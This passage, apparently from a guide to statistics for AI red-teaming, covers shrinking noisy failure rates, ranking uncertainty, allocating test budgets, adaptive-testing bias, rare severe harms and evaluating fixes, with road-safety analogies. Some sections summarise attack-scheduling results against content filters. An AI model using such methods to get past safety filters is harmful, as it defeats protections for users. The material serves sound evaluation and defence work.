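A road site may also improve between periods because somebody repaired it. Washington and Cheng suspected this when they found that only 47% of the worst 5% of sections appeared on both empirical Bayes lists, compared with 56% of the worst 10%. Splitting one red-team test into random halves avoids this problem because both halves test the same model.

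### How uncertain the ranks are

Shrinkage improves the estimates but leaves many of them close together, so small errors can change their order. In the earlier test of eight categories with 40 inputs each, the second- and third-worst categories had six and five failures. Under the fitted distribution, the category with six failures has only about a 61% chance of having the higher true rate. If the true rates were 15% and 12.5%, the team would need about 3,000 inputs in each category for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

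Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter discussed this problem for rankings of institutions in *League tables and their limitations* (1996). They proposed showing the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which redraws the data many times and re-ranks the institutions each time. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues report in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) that this method performs poorly when several items are nearly tied, as red-team categories often are.

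Their alternative builds on a general method by Mogstad and other colleagues. The analyst compares each category with every other and counts how many have significantly higher true rates (h) and how many have significantly lower ones (l). With m categories, the confidence set for the category's rank runs from h + 1 to m − l, where rank 1 is the worst. The significance tests must be strict enough that the chance of even one false claim is at most 5%.

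Suppose first that the team had decided in advance to study the category that turned out to have 12 failures. Fisher's exact test, with Holm's correction for seven comparisons, shows that its true failure rate is higher than those of the four categories with one, two, three and three failures, so it ranks somewhere from first to fourth among the eight.

But the team noticed this category because it came out worst, so the team needs confidence sets that hold for all eight categories at once. With that stricter correction, the only significant difference is between the category with 12 failures and the category with one. The category that came out worst could then rank anywhere from 1 to 7, and the team can rule out only one of the eight as the true worst.

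Under the empirical Bayes model, the category with 12 failures has about an 85% chance of having the highest true rate. This conclusion is stronger because the model assumes all the true rates come from the fitted distribution and does not require every comparison to be right at once. The 85% figure also leaves out uncertainty about the fitted distribution.

Confidence sets for ranks are often wide, even with large samples. An example in the software package *csranks* (2024) ranks countries by their mathematics scores on PISA, an international test of school students. The United Kingdom ranked 13th, with a 95% confidence set from 7th to 23rd. When the sets had to hold for all countries at once, Germany's ran from 7th to 24th, while Mexico's and Chile's contained only two ranks each. Ranks are usually least certain where many scores are close together.

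The choice of method also matters for small samples. In a survey of Australian voters, Bazylik and colleagues found that the confidence set for the Greens' rank in Greater Melbourne contained only fourth place under their exact method, but ran from third to seventh under bootstrap methods. Their exact method relies on each voter choosing one party, so a red team cannot use it unchanged, but it can use the same pairwise construction with a test suited to separate categories.

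### When to report a group instead of an order

A numbered list implies that the team knows which category is third and which is fourth. A team that doesn't know this can report an unordered group of the worst categories. Bazylik and colleagues describe a confidence set for the "τ-best", which contains all the items truly in the top τ with a chosen probability. The red-teaming equivalent is a group that contains all the truly worst k categories with a chosen probability. To build this group, the team starts with the full list and removes a category only if at least k others have significantly higher failure rates.

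For k = 1, this procedure leaves seven of the eight categories in the example, which is too many to be useful. The empirical Bayes model gives a smaller group, made up of the three categories with 12, six and five failures. If the fitted distribution is right, there is about a 95% chance that one of these three is truly the worst category.

A group is better than a ranked order when the team will treat all its members alike, for instance by testing each with another 200 inputs, or when the cut-off falls among several similar estimates. If a team planned to report its worst five categories but found that numbers four to eight were almost tied, it could report three clear cases and a second group of five. A ranked order makes sense when the differences are large compared with their uncertainty, or when the team has to choose one category and needs a best guess. In that case, it should publish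 the category's rank together with the probability that it is truly the worst.

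## Dividing red-teaming effort among categories

A team that gives most of its effort to the worst-scoring categories wastes effort on those that scored badly only by chance and neglects those that scored well only by chance. The US Federal Highway Administration's guide *Appendix D. Regression to the Mean* describes the same two errors for roads.

The table shows both errors in four invented categories. The shrunken rates are based on the assumption from earlier examples that true failure rates follow a Beta(2,18) distribution, which has a mean of 10%. The team divides its next 1,000 inputs in proportion to either the raw or the shrunken rates.

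| | Fraud | Hate | Privacy | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the last test | 3 of 10 | 22 of 100 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 100 |
| Raw rate | 30% | 22% | 0% | 5% |
| Shrunken rate | 16.7% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| Next inputs, by raw rate | 526 | 386 | 0 | 88 |
| Next inputs, by shrunken rate | 339 | 407 | 135 | 119 |

Dividing the inputs by raw failure rate gives fraud more than half of them because of three failures, and gives privacy none because of ten clean results. Yet fraud probably has a lower true rate than hate, and privacy's expected rate is slightly higher than malware's. Relying on raw rates can also lead the team to repair the wrong category. If it can repair only one, and a repair halves the failure rate, repairing hate should prevent 10 failures per 100 requests in that category, compared with 8.3 for fraud.

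### How counting failures creates a feedback loop

These errors can last indefinitely if the team compares failure counts instead of failure rates. The team finds more failures in a category when it makes more attempts there, and then makes still more attempts because of those failures. Some automated tools deliberately direct more effort to categories where they find failures. *CART* (2026), for example, gathers broad evidence first and then gives more of its remaining budget to the risk categories that produce failures. This is reasonable if the tool compares rates.

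Suppose a team tries 50 inputs in each of two categories that both have a true failure rate of 10%, and by chance finds eight failures in one and four in the other. If it divides the next 100 inputs in proportion to these counts, the first category gets 67 and the second gets 33. These inputs should produce about 6.7 and 3.3 new failures, so the totals stay at about two to one and the team will divide the next inputs the same way. But the observed failure rates move from 16% and 8% to about 12.6% and 8.8%, and will keep moving towards 10%.

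The best-studied case of this loop comes from policing. Some police departments use software that predicts from past records where crime will happen, and officers then add what they find on patrol to those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

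When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a random value whose probability distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every possible split is equally likely. When the rates differ, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, even if the rates are 11% and 10%.

That last result describes the very long run. Ignoring chance and starting from equal counts, the 11% area would not reach 90% of patrols until the other area's count had grown about three-billion-fold. With rates of 30% and 10%, the other area's count would only have to triple. A red team dividing its effort between similar categories is therefore more likely to keep an early split that arose by chance than to see one category receive all the effort.

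Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using 609 and 379 past incidents as the starting numbers of balls. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation eventually sent it 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it, even though the model assumed these reports reflected the true crime rates.

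The solution was to give each discovery less weight the more often officers visited the area. If officers go to one of two areas on 90% of days, the model discards 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. The simulated patrols then settled close to the correct shares. The correction also worked on PredPol, a commercial prediction program, although its results remained noisy.

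A red team can make this correction more easily because it knows how many inputs it has tried. Dividing failures by attempts removes the effect of uneven testing on the counts, but it doesn't help with a category that gets no new attempts, such as privacy in the table. The team should therefore choose some tests without regard to earlier results. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer sent to a random area each day would learn the true rates. If a team with 20 categories and 1,000 inputs per round spreads 200 of them evenly, every category gets ten new inputs.

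How to use the rest of the budget depends on the goal. In the four-category example, a team that splits the next 1,000 inputs by shrunken rates should find about 154 failures. It should find 170 if it splits them by raw rates, because that split is more concentrated, and 200 if it puts them all into the hate category. But a team that tested only hate would learn nothing about the other three categories.

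### Measuring failure rates

For a single failure rate averaged over all categories, the best division of inputs is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Each category's number of inputs is proportional to

W × √(p(1 − p)),

where W is the category's weight in the average, such as its share of real use, and p is its true failure rate. The square root is the standard deviation of one pass-or-fail result. It is largest at 50% and approaches zero for a category that almost always passes or almost always fails. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that such groups need fewer samples because their results hardly vary.

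Other ways of measuring rates need different divisions. The table divides 900 inputs among three equally weighted categories.

| Aim | True rate 2% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate overall average (Neyman) | 140 | 301 | 459 |
| Same error in percentage points in each category | 55 | 254 | 591 |
| Same error relative to each category's own rate | 731 | 134 | 35 |

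In this example, Neyman allocation reduces the expected squared error of the average by 16% compared with an equal split.

But nobody knows p before testing. *Position* (2025) proposes asking each individual test question a few times, estimating how much its results vary, and using the formula to divide the remaining budget. The split can be badly wrong when the initial sample is small. In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) simulated five groups with true error rates from 2% to 35% and compared several methods with the best possible allocation.

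| Method | Squared error, as a multiple of the best possible |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Two-step procedure | 3.8 to 38 |
| Always testing where the current estimates promise the largest gain | 4.7 to 79 |
| TS-Neyman | 1.0 to 1.1 |

If the first few results in a group are all passes, its estimated variation is zero, and the formula gives it no more tests. TS-Neyman avoids this by drawing a plausible amount of variation for each group at random before every test, so a group with little data sometimes gets a high value. On a real set of online comments, the best allocation of 2,000 labels gave 703 to the fifth of comments on which a classifier was least confident. TS-Neyman gave them 695, while the method that used its current estimates directly gave them 1,506.

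A simpler way for a red team to avoid most of the danger is to set a minimum number of inputs per category and use shrunken rates in the formula. Privacy, with no failures in ten inputs, would then enter the formula as 6.7% instead of zero. To choose the minimum, the team can divide three by the lowest failure rate it would regret missing. If the true rate is 5%, 60 independent inputs have about a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend minimum quotas, because a method that optimises a single average can neglect groups that matter for safety.

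Several recent methods further reduce the effort of measurement. For example, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller model's inconsistency to predict where a larger model's results would vary. The method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average for the same precision, though it was tested on knowledge and image understanding, not safety.

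In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated how many prompts a model handles correctly more than a set share of the time. At each step, they reran the prompt whose result was expected to reduce the uncertainty most. On two benchmarks for AI agents, this took 43% to 44% fewer runs than repeating every prompt equally often. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts, it took no fewer runs when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate, because the model refused nearly all the prompts about 95% of the time and each one needed many runs to tell whether its rate was above the threshold. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it took 54% to 84% fewer runs.

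Estimating an average accurately can also be the wrong goal for a release decision. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation may rarely test the prompts that most limit how quickly evidence for the decision builds up.

### Finding new failures

When the goal is to find failures to repair, the team should favour categories that probably have high rates while still trying those it knows little about. Thompson sampling does this in three steps:

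1. Give each category a beta distribution with parameters a + failures and b + passes, as in the shrinkage formula.
2. Draw one possible true rate at random from each distribution.
3. Test an input in the category with the highest draw, record the result and repeat.

In the four-category example, hate would get most of the inputs at first. Fraud's draw would be higher than hate's a little under a third of the time, because fraud's true failure rate is very uncertain after ten inputs. If new tests kept finding failures in fraud, its share would grow. Privacy would get only an occasional test, so the team would still need to set a minimum number of tests for it.

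Adaptive searches can find far more failures than fixed ones. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), an automated search found 47 confirmed failures across six categories of one open model. On the same budget, human experts found 12 and attacks built from templates found 18. These counts compare search methods and are weak evidence of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

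Adaptation matters most when old results no longer apply. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 with a fixed library of 30 attacks and up to five attempts per harmful request. Trying the attacks in order of past success worked on 77% of the requests, but on only 19% after a content filter was added. With the filter in place, Thompson sampling, which updated the order as results came in, reached 25.4%, and a method that also used a language model to match attacks to requests reached 34.6%. Most of the fall therefore came from the filter itself, but testing in the outdated order missed some of the remaining weaknesses. The results for Thompson sampling with the filter varied by seven percentage points depending on the order of the requests, so comparisons of methods based on a single run are unreliable.

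A search can also keep returning to one known weakness. According to *AutoPI* (2026), this happens when success is the only reward, and even OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red narrowed to a small class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. A team looking for new failures should count only those that differ from earlier ones, and report the failure rate together with the number of categories and attack styles it covered. *RedTWIZ* (2025) used similar adaptive methods to choose attack strategies, with a simple rotation through all the strategies as its baseline.

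### Reducing expected harm

A category with a high failure rate may do little harm if few people send such requests. For each possible repair, the team can estimate

harm prevented per day = requests per day × failure rate × severity × share of failures removed,

and divide by the cost of the repair. Suppose that one category has a 20% failure rate and 1,000 requests a day, and that a repair would remove 30% of the failures. Another has a 6% failure rate and 10,000 requests a day, and a repair would remove half. If the failures are equally serious, the first repair prevents 60 a day and the second prevents 300. Unless the second costs more than five times as much, it should come first. The failure rates should be shrunken estimates, ideally from inputs that resemble real requests and not from selected hard cases.

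Testing reduces harm only if its results could change what the team does. If one repair is better than the rest under every plausible failure rate, further tests to rank the categories are unnecessary. The team should use its test inputs where two repairs are similar in value and the failure rates are uncertain, or where a bad result would delay a release.

### How adaptive testing biases the observed rates

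When earlier results determine how much testing a category gets, its observed failure rate is a biased estimate of its true rate. Suppose a category's true rate is 10%. The team tries ten inputs, stops if it finds no failures, and otherwise tries 90 more. About 35% of the time, it stops with an observed rate of zero. In the other cases, the extra inputs bring the observed rate close to 10%, so the average observed rate is 6.9%.

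*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains the asymmetry. A category that looks bad by chance gets more tests, which correct the error, but a category that looks good by chance gets few, so its score stays too low. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove that the average error is

−(covariance of the observed rate and the number of tests) / (average number of tests).

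Thompson sampling gives more tests to categories with more failures, so the covariance is positive and the observed failure rates are too low on average. This holds when the category and the total number of tests are both chosen in advance.

Stopping rules can have the opposite effect. If a team tests a category with a true failure rate of 10% until the first failure and then calculates the rate, the average estimate is about 26%. Selecting the category with the highest observed rate also biases its estimate upward, as in the winner's curse. Shin and colleagues show that when all these practices are combined, the net error can be in either direction, so a team cannot assume the biases cancel.

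The tests spread evenly across categories give unbiased failure rates, provided that the team reports every category, because earlier results did not influence how those tests were divided. Kher and colleagues note that Bayesian estimates also remain valid when earlier results determine what to test next. The shrinkage formula therefore still works on the full counts if its starting distribution is right. But the team should estimate that distribution from the evenly spread tests, because pooling all results would overweight the categories that looked worst.

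### Rare and severe harms

The rules for ordinary categories can work badly for harms such as help with a biological weapon. Neyman allocation assigns few inputs to a category in which the model almost never fails, and Thompson sampling soon shifts tests to categories where failures are easier to find. But a category with no observed failures may have had too few tests to show one.

Kaur calculates how much a clean result proves. The calculation compares an elevated failure rate with an acceptable one half as high. If the elevated rate is p, a test with no failures in n independent inputs multiplies the odds that the risk is elevated by

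[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

The table gives the number of clean inputs needed to reduce these odds by a given factor.

| Elevated failure rate | Halve the odds | Cut them tenfold | Cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

At a 1% failure rate, a benchmark of ordinary size can provide useful evidence. But if a team can test at most 100,000 inputs, finding no failures cannot even halve the odds that the rate is elevated once the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The exact limit depends on the acceptable rate, which is assumed here to be half the elevated rate. If it were zero, about half as many inputs would be enough,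 but the number would still grow tenfold each time the harm became ten times rarer.

More severe harms require more evidence before release. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the two levels of risk start out equally likely. The odds of elevated risk must then fall a hundredfold before release is justified. At a failure rate of 0.01%, that takes 92,097 clean inputs. A rare, severe harm can therefore need far more testing than a common, minor one.

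Better tests can achieve more than larger ones. In Kaur's example, an expert campaign would produce the harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds of elevated risk fall ninefold. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, even five campaigns that find nothing cut the odds less than eightfold. A team can estimate the 90% figure by running the same campaign on a model known to produce the harm. It must also count the whole campaign as one trial, because an expert who adjusts each prompt after seeing the last response is not making independent attempts.

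Rare failures also appear when users repeat the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model gave harmful responses to 1.6% of them in a single attempt, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts each. The paper's statistical method estimated these small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) saves samples by concentrating on partly written responses that seem more likely to end in the rare failure. These methods are useful because ordinary sampling is impractical for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*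 (2026). But they estimate risk only for the requests tested, and cannot rule out that someone will find a more effective request.

A team should therefore reserve tests for rare, severe harms before it divides the rest among categories. The number reserved should depend on the severity of the harm and the failure rate the team needs to rule out, and should not be cut because of low scores in earlier rounds. If the team cannot run enough tests to rule out that rate, it can still report the upper limit that a result with no failures supports. For instance, if 520 independent inputs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

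## Testing whether a fix worked

Once a team has chosen its categories and tried to fix them, it needs to estimate how often the model would have failed without the fix. Scores from the first test usually overestimate this rate because the team chose the categories for their high scores. The five designs below, ordered from strongest to weakest, give a better baseline. The last needs only old counts for its baseline.

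### Fixing a random half of the worst categories

The team lists its worst categories, picks half of them at random, fixes only those, and retests the whole list with new inputs. On average, both halves had the same bad luck in the first test, so both should regress toward the mean by the same amount. Any difference between them on the retest comes from the fix or from chance.

Suppose ten categories average a 22% failure rate in the first test. On the retest, the five fixed categories average 12% and the five unfixed ones 18%. In a simple before-after comparison, the fix would appear to reduce failures by 45%, but the fixed categories' failure rate was only 33% lower than that of the unfixed ones. There are 252 ways to choose five categories from ten, so a useless fix would leave all five fixed categories below all five unfixed ones only about one time in 252. With two fixed categories out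 of four, the same result would happen by chance one time in six.

The main drawback of choosing at random which problems to fix is that half of the known problems remain for another round. The *Highway Safety Manual* (2009), an American guide for road engineers, explains that randomised experiments are rare because agencies are reluctant to choose sites at random. *Why are there so few experimental road safety evaluation studies* (Elvik, 2021) adds that most of the few experiments found no effect, which could discourage researchers from repeating them. A red team can reduce the drawback by fixing the most severe problems immediately and randomising among the rest.

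Randomising works less well when the fix is further training, which can also change responses in the unfixed categories. If those categories improve too, comparing them with the fixed ones understates the total benefit. A team with the resources for a second training run can train another copy of the model in the same way but without the fix examples, then compare the two copies in every category. Copies can differ by chance, so training several of each would be better.

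### Running both models on fresh inputs

A team that wants to fix every bad category can write new inputs after choosing the categories. It then runs the old and new models on these inputs at the same time, with the same settings and judge. The new inputs played no part in the selection, so the old model's score on them is an unbiased baseline.

Using the same inputs for both models also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that the old model fails on 44 of 200 new inputs and the new model on 26. Both fail on 16 of them, so 28 inputs defeat only the old model and 10 defeat only the new one. The failure rate fell by nine percentage points, with a standard error of

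√[28 + 10 − (28 − 10)²/200] / 200 = 3.0 points.

The 95% interval for the fall is about 3 to 15 points. With separate sets of 200 inputs, the standard error would be 3.8 points.

This design shows whether the new model is better in the chosen categories, but it does not prove that the fix caused the improvement. The team may have chosen a category because of a quirk in the old model that any retraining would have removed. Comparing the new model with a copy retrained without the fix examples would help settle this.

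The team has to pay for the extra inputs and keep the old model available. Road agencies can get a similar baseline by using a "lag period", as De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues call it in *The Magnitude of the Regression to the Mean Effect in Traffic Crashes*. The agency chooses its sites, postpones the repairs for some years, and uses the crashes in that period as the "before" count. People may oppose the delay when crashes are causing injuries, whereas a red team may be able to collect its new baseline in an afternoon.

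### Splitting the first test

If the team cannot run the old model again, it can randomly divide the first test's inputs into two halves. It then uses one half to select the categories and the other to measure their baseline failure rates. In the earlier example of twenty categories with true failure rates of 10% and 50 inputs each, the category that did worst in the selection half would have an average failure rate of about 22% in that half and 10% in the baseline half.

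The team has to select the categories using only one half of the results. If it chose them from the full results, both halves of the data for those categories contain some of the bad luck, and splitting the data afterwards does not remove it. Near-duplicate prompts also need to stay in the same half.

Splitting makes both the choice and the baseline less accurate. The baseline is also older than the retest, so a change of judge or settings could look like an effect of the fix. If the team plans to reuse the baseline inputs in the retest, it should not show them to the people developing the fix.

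### Matching fixed categories with unfixed ones

A team can also compare each fixed category with an unfixed one that had a similar first score from a similar number of inputs. The two should regress by similar amounts, and any general change in the model or judge affects both.

Good matches are scarce because the team usually fixes the worst categories. In the earlier test of eight categories, the worst had a 30% failure rate and should fall by 6.4 points without a fix. The next worst had a 15% rate and should fall by only 1.3 points. Using the next worst as the comparison would leave most of the regression in the estimate of the fix's effect.

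Comparison groups also need plenty of data. The *Highway Safety Manual* recommends at least 10 to 20 untreated sites with 650 crashes in total. An evaluation by BITRE, the Australian government's transport research bureau, cites Canadian work by Hauer and colleagues, which found that similarity between treated and comparison sites began to matter only when the comparison group had several hundred crashes. With fewer, random variation was the larger problem. A red team with only a few unfixed categories may therefore do better to pool them than to search for one that perfectly matches the fixed category.

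### An empirical Bayes estimate from old counts

If the team has only the old counts, it can shrink them before using them as a baseline. The *Highway Safety Manual* gives a 14-step procedure for this. The example below adapts that procedure to the eight-category test, where the fitted distribution of true rates was Beta(2.3, 18.4). The team fixes the three worst categories and tries 100 new inputs in each.

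| | Worst | Second worst | Third worst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures before, in 40 inputs | 12 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| Plain forecast for 100 inputs | 30 | 15 | 12.5 | 57.5 |
| Empirical Bayes forecast for 100 inputs | 23.6 | 13.7 | 12.1 | 49.4 |
| Failures after, in 100 inputs | 14 | 11 | 8 | 33 |

1. Forecast the failures without a fix. Multiply each category's shrunken rate by its number of new inputs and add up the results. The total, E, is 49.4.
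2. Calculate the variance of the forecast. For a category with shrunken rate m, the variance of the true rate is m(1 − m)/(a + b + n + 1), where n is the number of old inputs. Multiply it by the square of the number of new inputs and add up the categories. The total, V, is 65.6.
3. Divide the observed failures, O, by the forecast. The ratio R is 33/49.4, or 0.668.
4. Divide R by 1 + V/E². Dividing by an uncertain forecast makes the ratio slightly too high on average, and this step corrects it to 0.651. The estimated reduction is 35%.
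5. Calculate the standard error, R × √[(1/O + V/E²) / (1 + V/E²)]. It is 0.158, or about 16 percentage points.
6. Divide the reduction by its standard error. The manual treats a result of 2 or more as significant at roughly the 95% level, and here it is 2.2.

A plain comparison would have given a 43% reduction. The corrected estimate is 35%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 66%. Even this interval is too narrow, because it leaves out uncertainty about the fitted distribution. Setting the weight on each category's own data to the limits calculated earlier would give reductions of about 15% and 41%.

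The choice of distribution can also have a large effect on the estimated regression, as Maher and Mountain (2009) show in *The sensitivity of estimates of regression to the mean*. In *An Investigation into the Effect of Regression to the Mean*, Robinson studied 56 mobile speed-camera sites in north-east England, where average casualties fell from 7.8 to 5.3 over two-year periods. Robinson argues that the usual gamma distribution was not the most suitable for these sites.

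The procedure also needs to adjust for anything else that changed between the tests. In road studies, the main changes are in traffic and the length of the two periods. For a red team, the change could be a new judge or a general change in the model, and the unfixed categories provide a rough check for these. The five unfixed categories in the example should produce 40.6 failures in 500 new inputs. If they produced only 36, the team could lower its forecast for the fixed categories by the same proportion, and the estimated reduction would drop from 35% to about 27%. But 36 failures are too few to measure the trend well, and the fix may have caused part of the drop in the unfixed categories.

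The manual's example, which uses invented data, shows how much a trend can matter. Thirteen road sections had 122 crashes in the five years before the agency built passing lanes and 30 in the two years after. The unadjusted reduction in crashes per year is 39%. The empirical Bayes method, which also allows for a slight fall in traffic, predicts 42.9 crashes in those two years without the lanes, and so gives a reduction of 30.5%. But crashes per year also fell by 31% at 15 similar sections without new lanes. Compared with those sections, the lanes would have reduced crashes by only about 11%. Empirical Bayes corrects for regression to the mean, but it doesn't account for a general trend unless the prediction equation includes it.

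The results for single sections in that example range from 89% more crashes than forecast to no crashes. A team should therefore judge a fix by its effect on the whole group of categories, unless each category has many inputs.

### How much corrections changed the results on roads

Yellow bars painted across a road at decreasing intervals slow drivers as they approach a roundabout. In a British trial with control sites, the bars reduced the accidents they were meant to prevent by 57%. The table shows the reductions calculated from the treated sites alone, first by a plain comparison and then with Robbins's rule. Each row adds sites with fewer earlier accidents to those in the row above.

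| Treated sites included | Plain reduction | Corrected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 74% | 63% |
| 15 | 76% | 63% |
| 27 | 66% | 52% |
| 36 | 64% | 60% |

All four corrected figures are closer to the controlled result, but they are not independent confirmations because the same sites appear in several rows. Counts from before the bars were painted show the regression directly. The 34 roundabout approaches with five or more accidents in one year together had 261 accidents that year and 202 the next, a fall of 23%.

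Controlling for confounding factors has sometimes removed the whole apparent benefit of a fix. *Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic*, by De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues, summarises a 1997 review by Elvik of 36 before-after studies of treatments at blackspots, which are road sites with many crashes. Studies that controlled for no confounding factors reported crash reductions of about 50% to 90%, while those that controlled for trends, regression to the mean and the movement of crashes to other sites found no statistically significant effect. The studies also evaluated different treatments, so better controls may not explain the whole difference.

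Later evaluations suggest that some programmes do work. In Flanders, the government selected blackspots based on their crashes from 1997 to 1999 and began rebuilding them several years later. De Pauw and colleagues evaluated 134 rebuilt junctions. They left out the selection years, and one of their comparison groups was other blackspots still awaiting treatment. Injury crashes fell by 24% to 27%, and crashes with serious or fatal injuries fell by 40% to 52%. They also cite an Australian evaluation of 1,599 projects. Its baseline was the period between the funding application and the start of work, and crashes involving death or injury fell by 30%.

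The delay in Flanders also let researchers test whether a long "before" period prevents regression. Sharma and Datta had earlier concluded that the effect becomes insignificant with three or more years of data. De Pauw and colleagues compared the three selection years with the next three, before any rebuilding. They estimated that regression reduced injury crashes by almost 9% and severe crashes by 37%, after allowing for the general trend.

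These figures are averages across junctions. A second analysis gave more weight to junctions with more crashes and found smaller falls, of about 5% and 21%. It probably understates the effect, because a junction whose crashes fell by chance received less weight. In both analyses, three years were not enough for severe crashes, which are rarer, so their counts depend more on luck. A large red-team test can have the same problem if it produces only a few failures in each category.

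With empirical Bayes, these junctions showed no significant change, which is the correct result for untreated sites. However, De Pauw and colleagues used a crash model fitted to Flemish blackspot data from 2000 to 2003. These years include the whole "after" period, so this was an easier test than forecasting crashes from earlier data alone.

*Costing lives or saving lives* (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2004) estimated how much of the change in accidents within 500 metres of 62 British speed cameras came from the cameras, from trend and from regression to the mean. The trend and regression rows in the table were calculated by subtraction from the paper's rounded figures.

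| Contribution to the change, in percentage points | All injury accidents | Fatal and serious accidents |
|---|---|---|
| National trend | +4 | −5 |
| Regression to the mean | −5 | −18 |
| Drivers choosing other routes | −5 | −5 |
| Lower speeds and other changes in driving | −20 | −6 |
| Total observed change | −26 | −34 |

For all injury accidents, the cameras account for nearly the whole fall. For fatal and serious accidents, they account for 11 of the 34 percentage points, and the 95% interval for their effect ranges from a 26% reduction to a 9% increase. The data therefore do not show whether the cameras prevented serious accidents at these sites. A larger British evaluation of 216 cameras, which De Pauw and colleagues cite, similarly found that regression to the mean accounted for a 7% fall in injury crashes and a 35% fall in fatal and serious crashes.

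### What a better baseline cannot repair

All these methods correct the baseline for luck, but they cannot help if the scores before and after the fix measure different things or the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates.

Their first condition, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. In one published comparison, one attack method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first counted as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the other had only one response per request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The same mistake can make a useless fix look excellent. If each response has a 5% chance of failure, a test that allows ten attempts per prompt will report a 40% failure rate. Retesting with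 one attempt per prompt would report 5%, an apparent 88% reduction, even if the fix did nothing.

The other condition, measurement validity, requires that the scores accurately measure those quantities. An automated judge detects some share of the real failures, its true positive rate, and wrongly flags some share of the safe responses, its false positive rate. The expected score is

true positive rate × real failure rate + false positive rate × (1 − real failure rate).

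Suppose 20% of responses are real failures both before and after a fix, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses each time. The fix changes the model's style, so the judge now detects 70% of failures instead of 90%. The measured failure rate falls from 22% to 18%, although the model is no safer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system. To compare the model before and after a fix, human experts could label a sample of responses from both versions without knowing which version wrote them.

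The prompts can be invalid as well. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test set. They found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. A fix that makes the model refuse all ten would lower the measured failure rate partly by blocking useful answers.

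A fix may also cover the tested inputs without solving the wider problem. In an earlier example, a category with 15 failures in 50 inputs had an expected true rate of about 24%. A filter that recognises only those 15 prompts would reduce the failures on the same 50 inputs to zero but leave the rate on new inputs at about 24%. Empirical Bayes would not reveal this, because it corrects the old score and accepts the new one. The team has to test the fix on inputs further from those it used to develop it:

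| Inputs for the retest | What a low failure rate would show |
|---|---|
| The prompts used to develop the fix | The fix covers the known failures |
| Rewordings of those prompts | It does not depend on their exact wording |
| New requests in the category, written by people who have not seen the fix | It works across the category |
| New attacks developed against the fixed model | It withstands attempts to get around it |

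### When unfixed categories get worse

After a fix, failure rates may rise in categories that the team left alone. Attackers may have moved to those categories, or the fix may have damaged the model's behaviour there. The rise could also be regression to the mean, because categories that weren't selected often had measured failure rates that were low by chance.

In the eight-category example, the five unfixed categories had 13 failures in 200 inputs, a rate of 6.5%. Their shrunken rates average 8.1%, so the team should expect the failure rate to rise by about a quarter on the retest even if nothing has changed. If the retest finds 36 failures in 500 new inputs, the 7.2% rate is better than expected, although a direct comparison with 6.5% would suggest that these categories had become worse.

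Road-safety researchers argued for years over a similar pattern. According to Commercial Motor's *Do accidents move down the road* (1984), Boyle and Wright of Middlesex Polytechnic studied 133 treated blackspots in London. Accidents fell by 22% at the treated sites over three years but rose by 10% on neighbouring roads and junctions. The researchers called this accident migration. One possible explanation is risk compensation, in which drivers respond to a safer road by taking more risks.

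Maher suggested a statistical explanation, which *Spatial modelling of road accident data* (1992) set out to test with the London data and new data from Birmingham. Neighbouring sites tend to have similar long-run accident rates, so the roads around a blackspot are often dangerous too. Some of them may have stayed off the list only because they had few accidents by chance. Their accident counts would rise towards their usual level after the blackspot was treated, even if no driver had changed behaviour.

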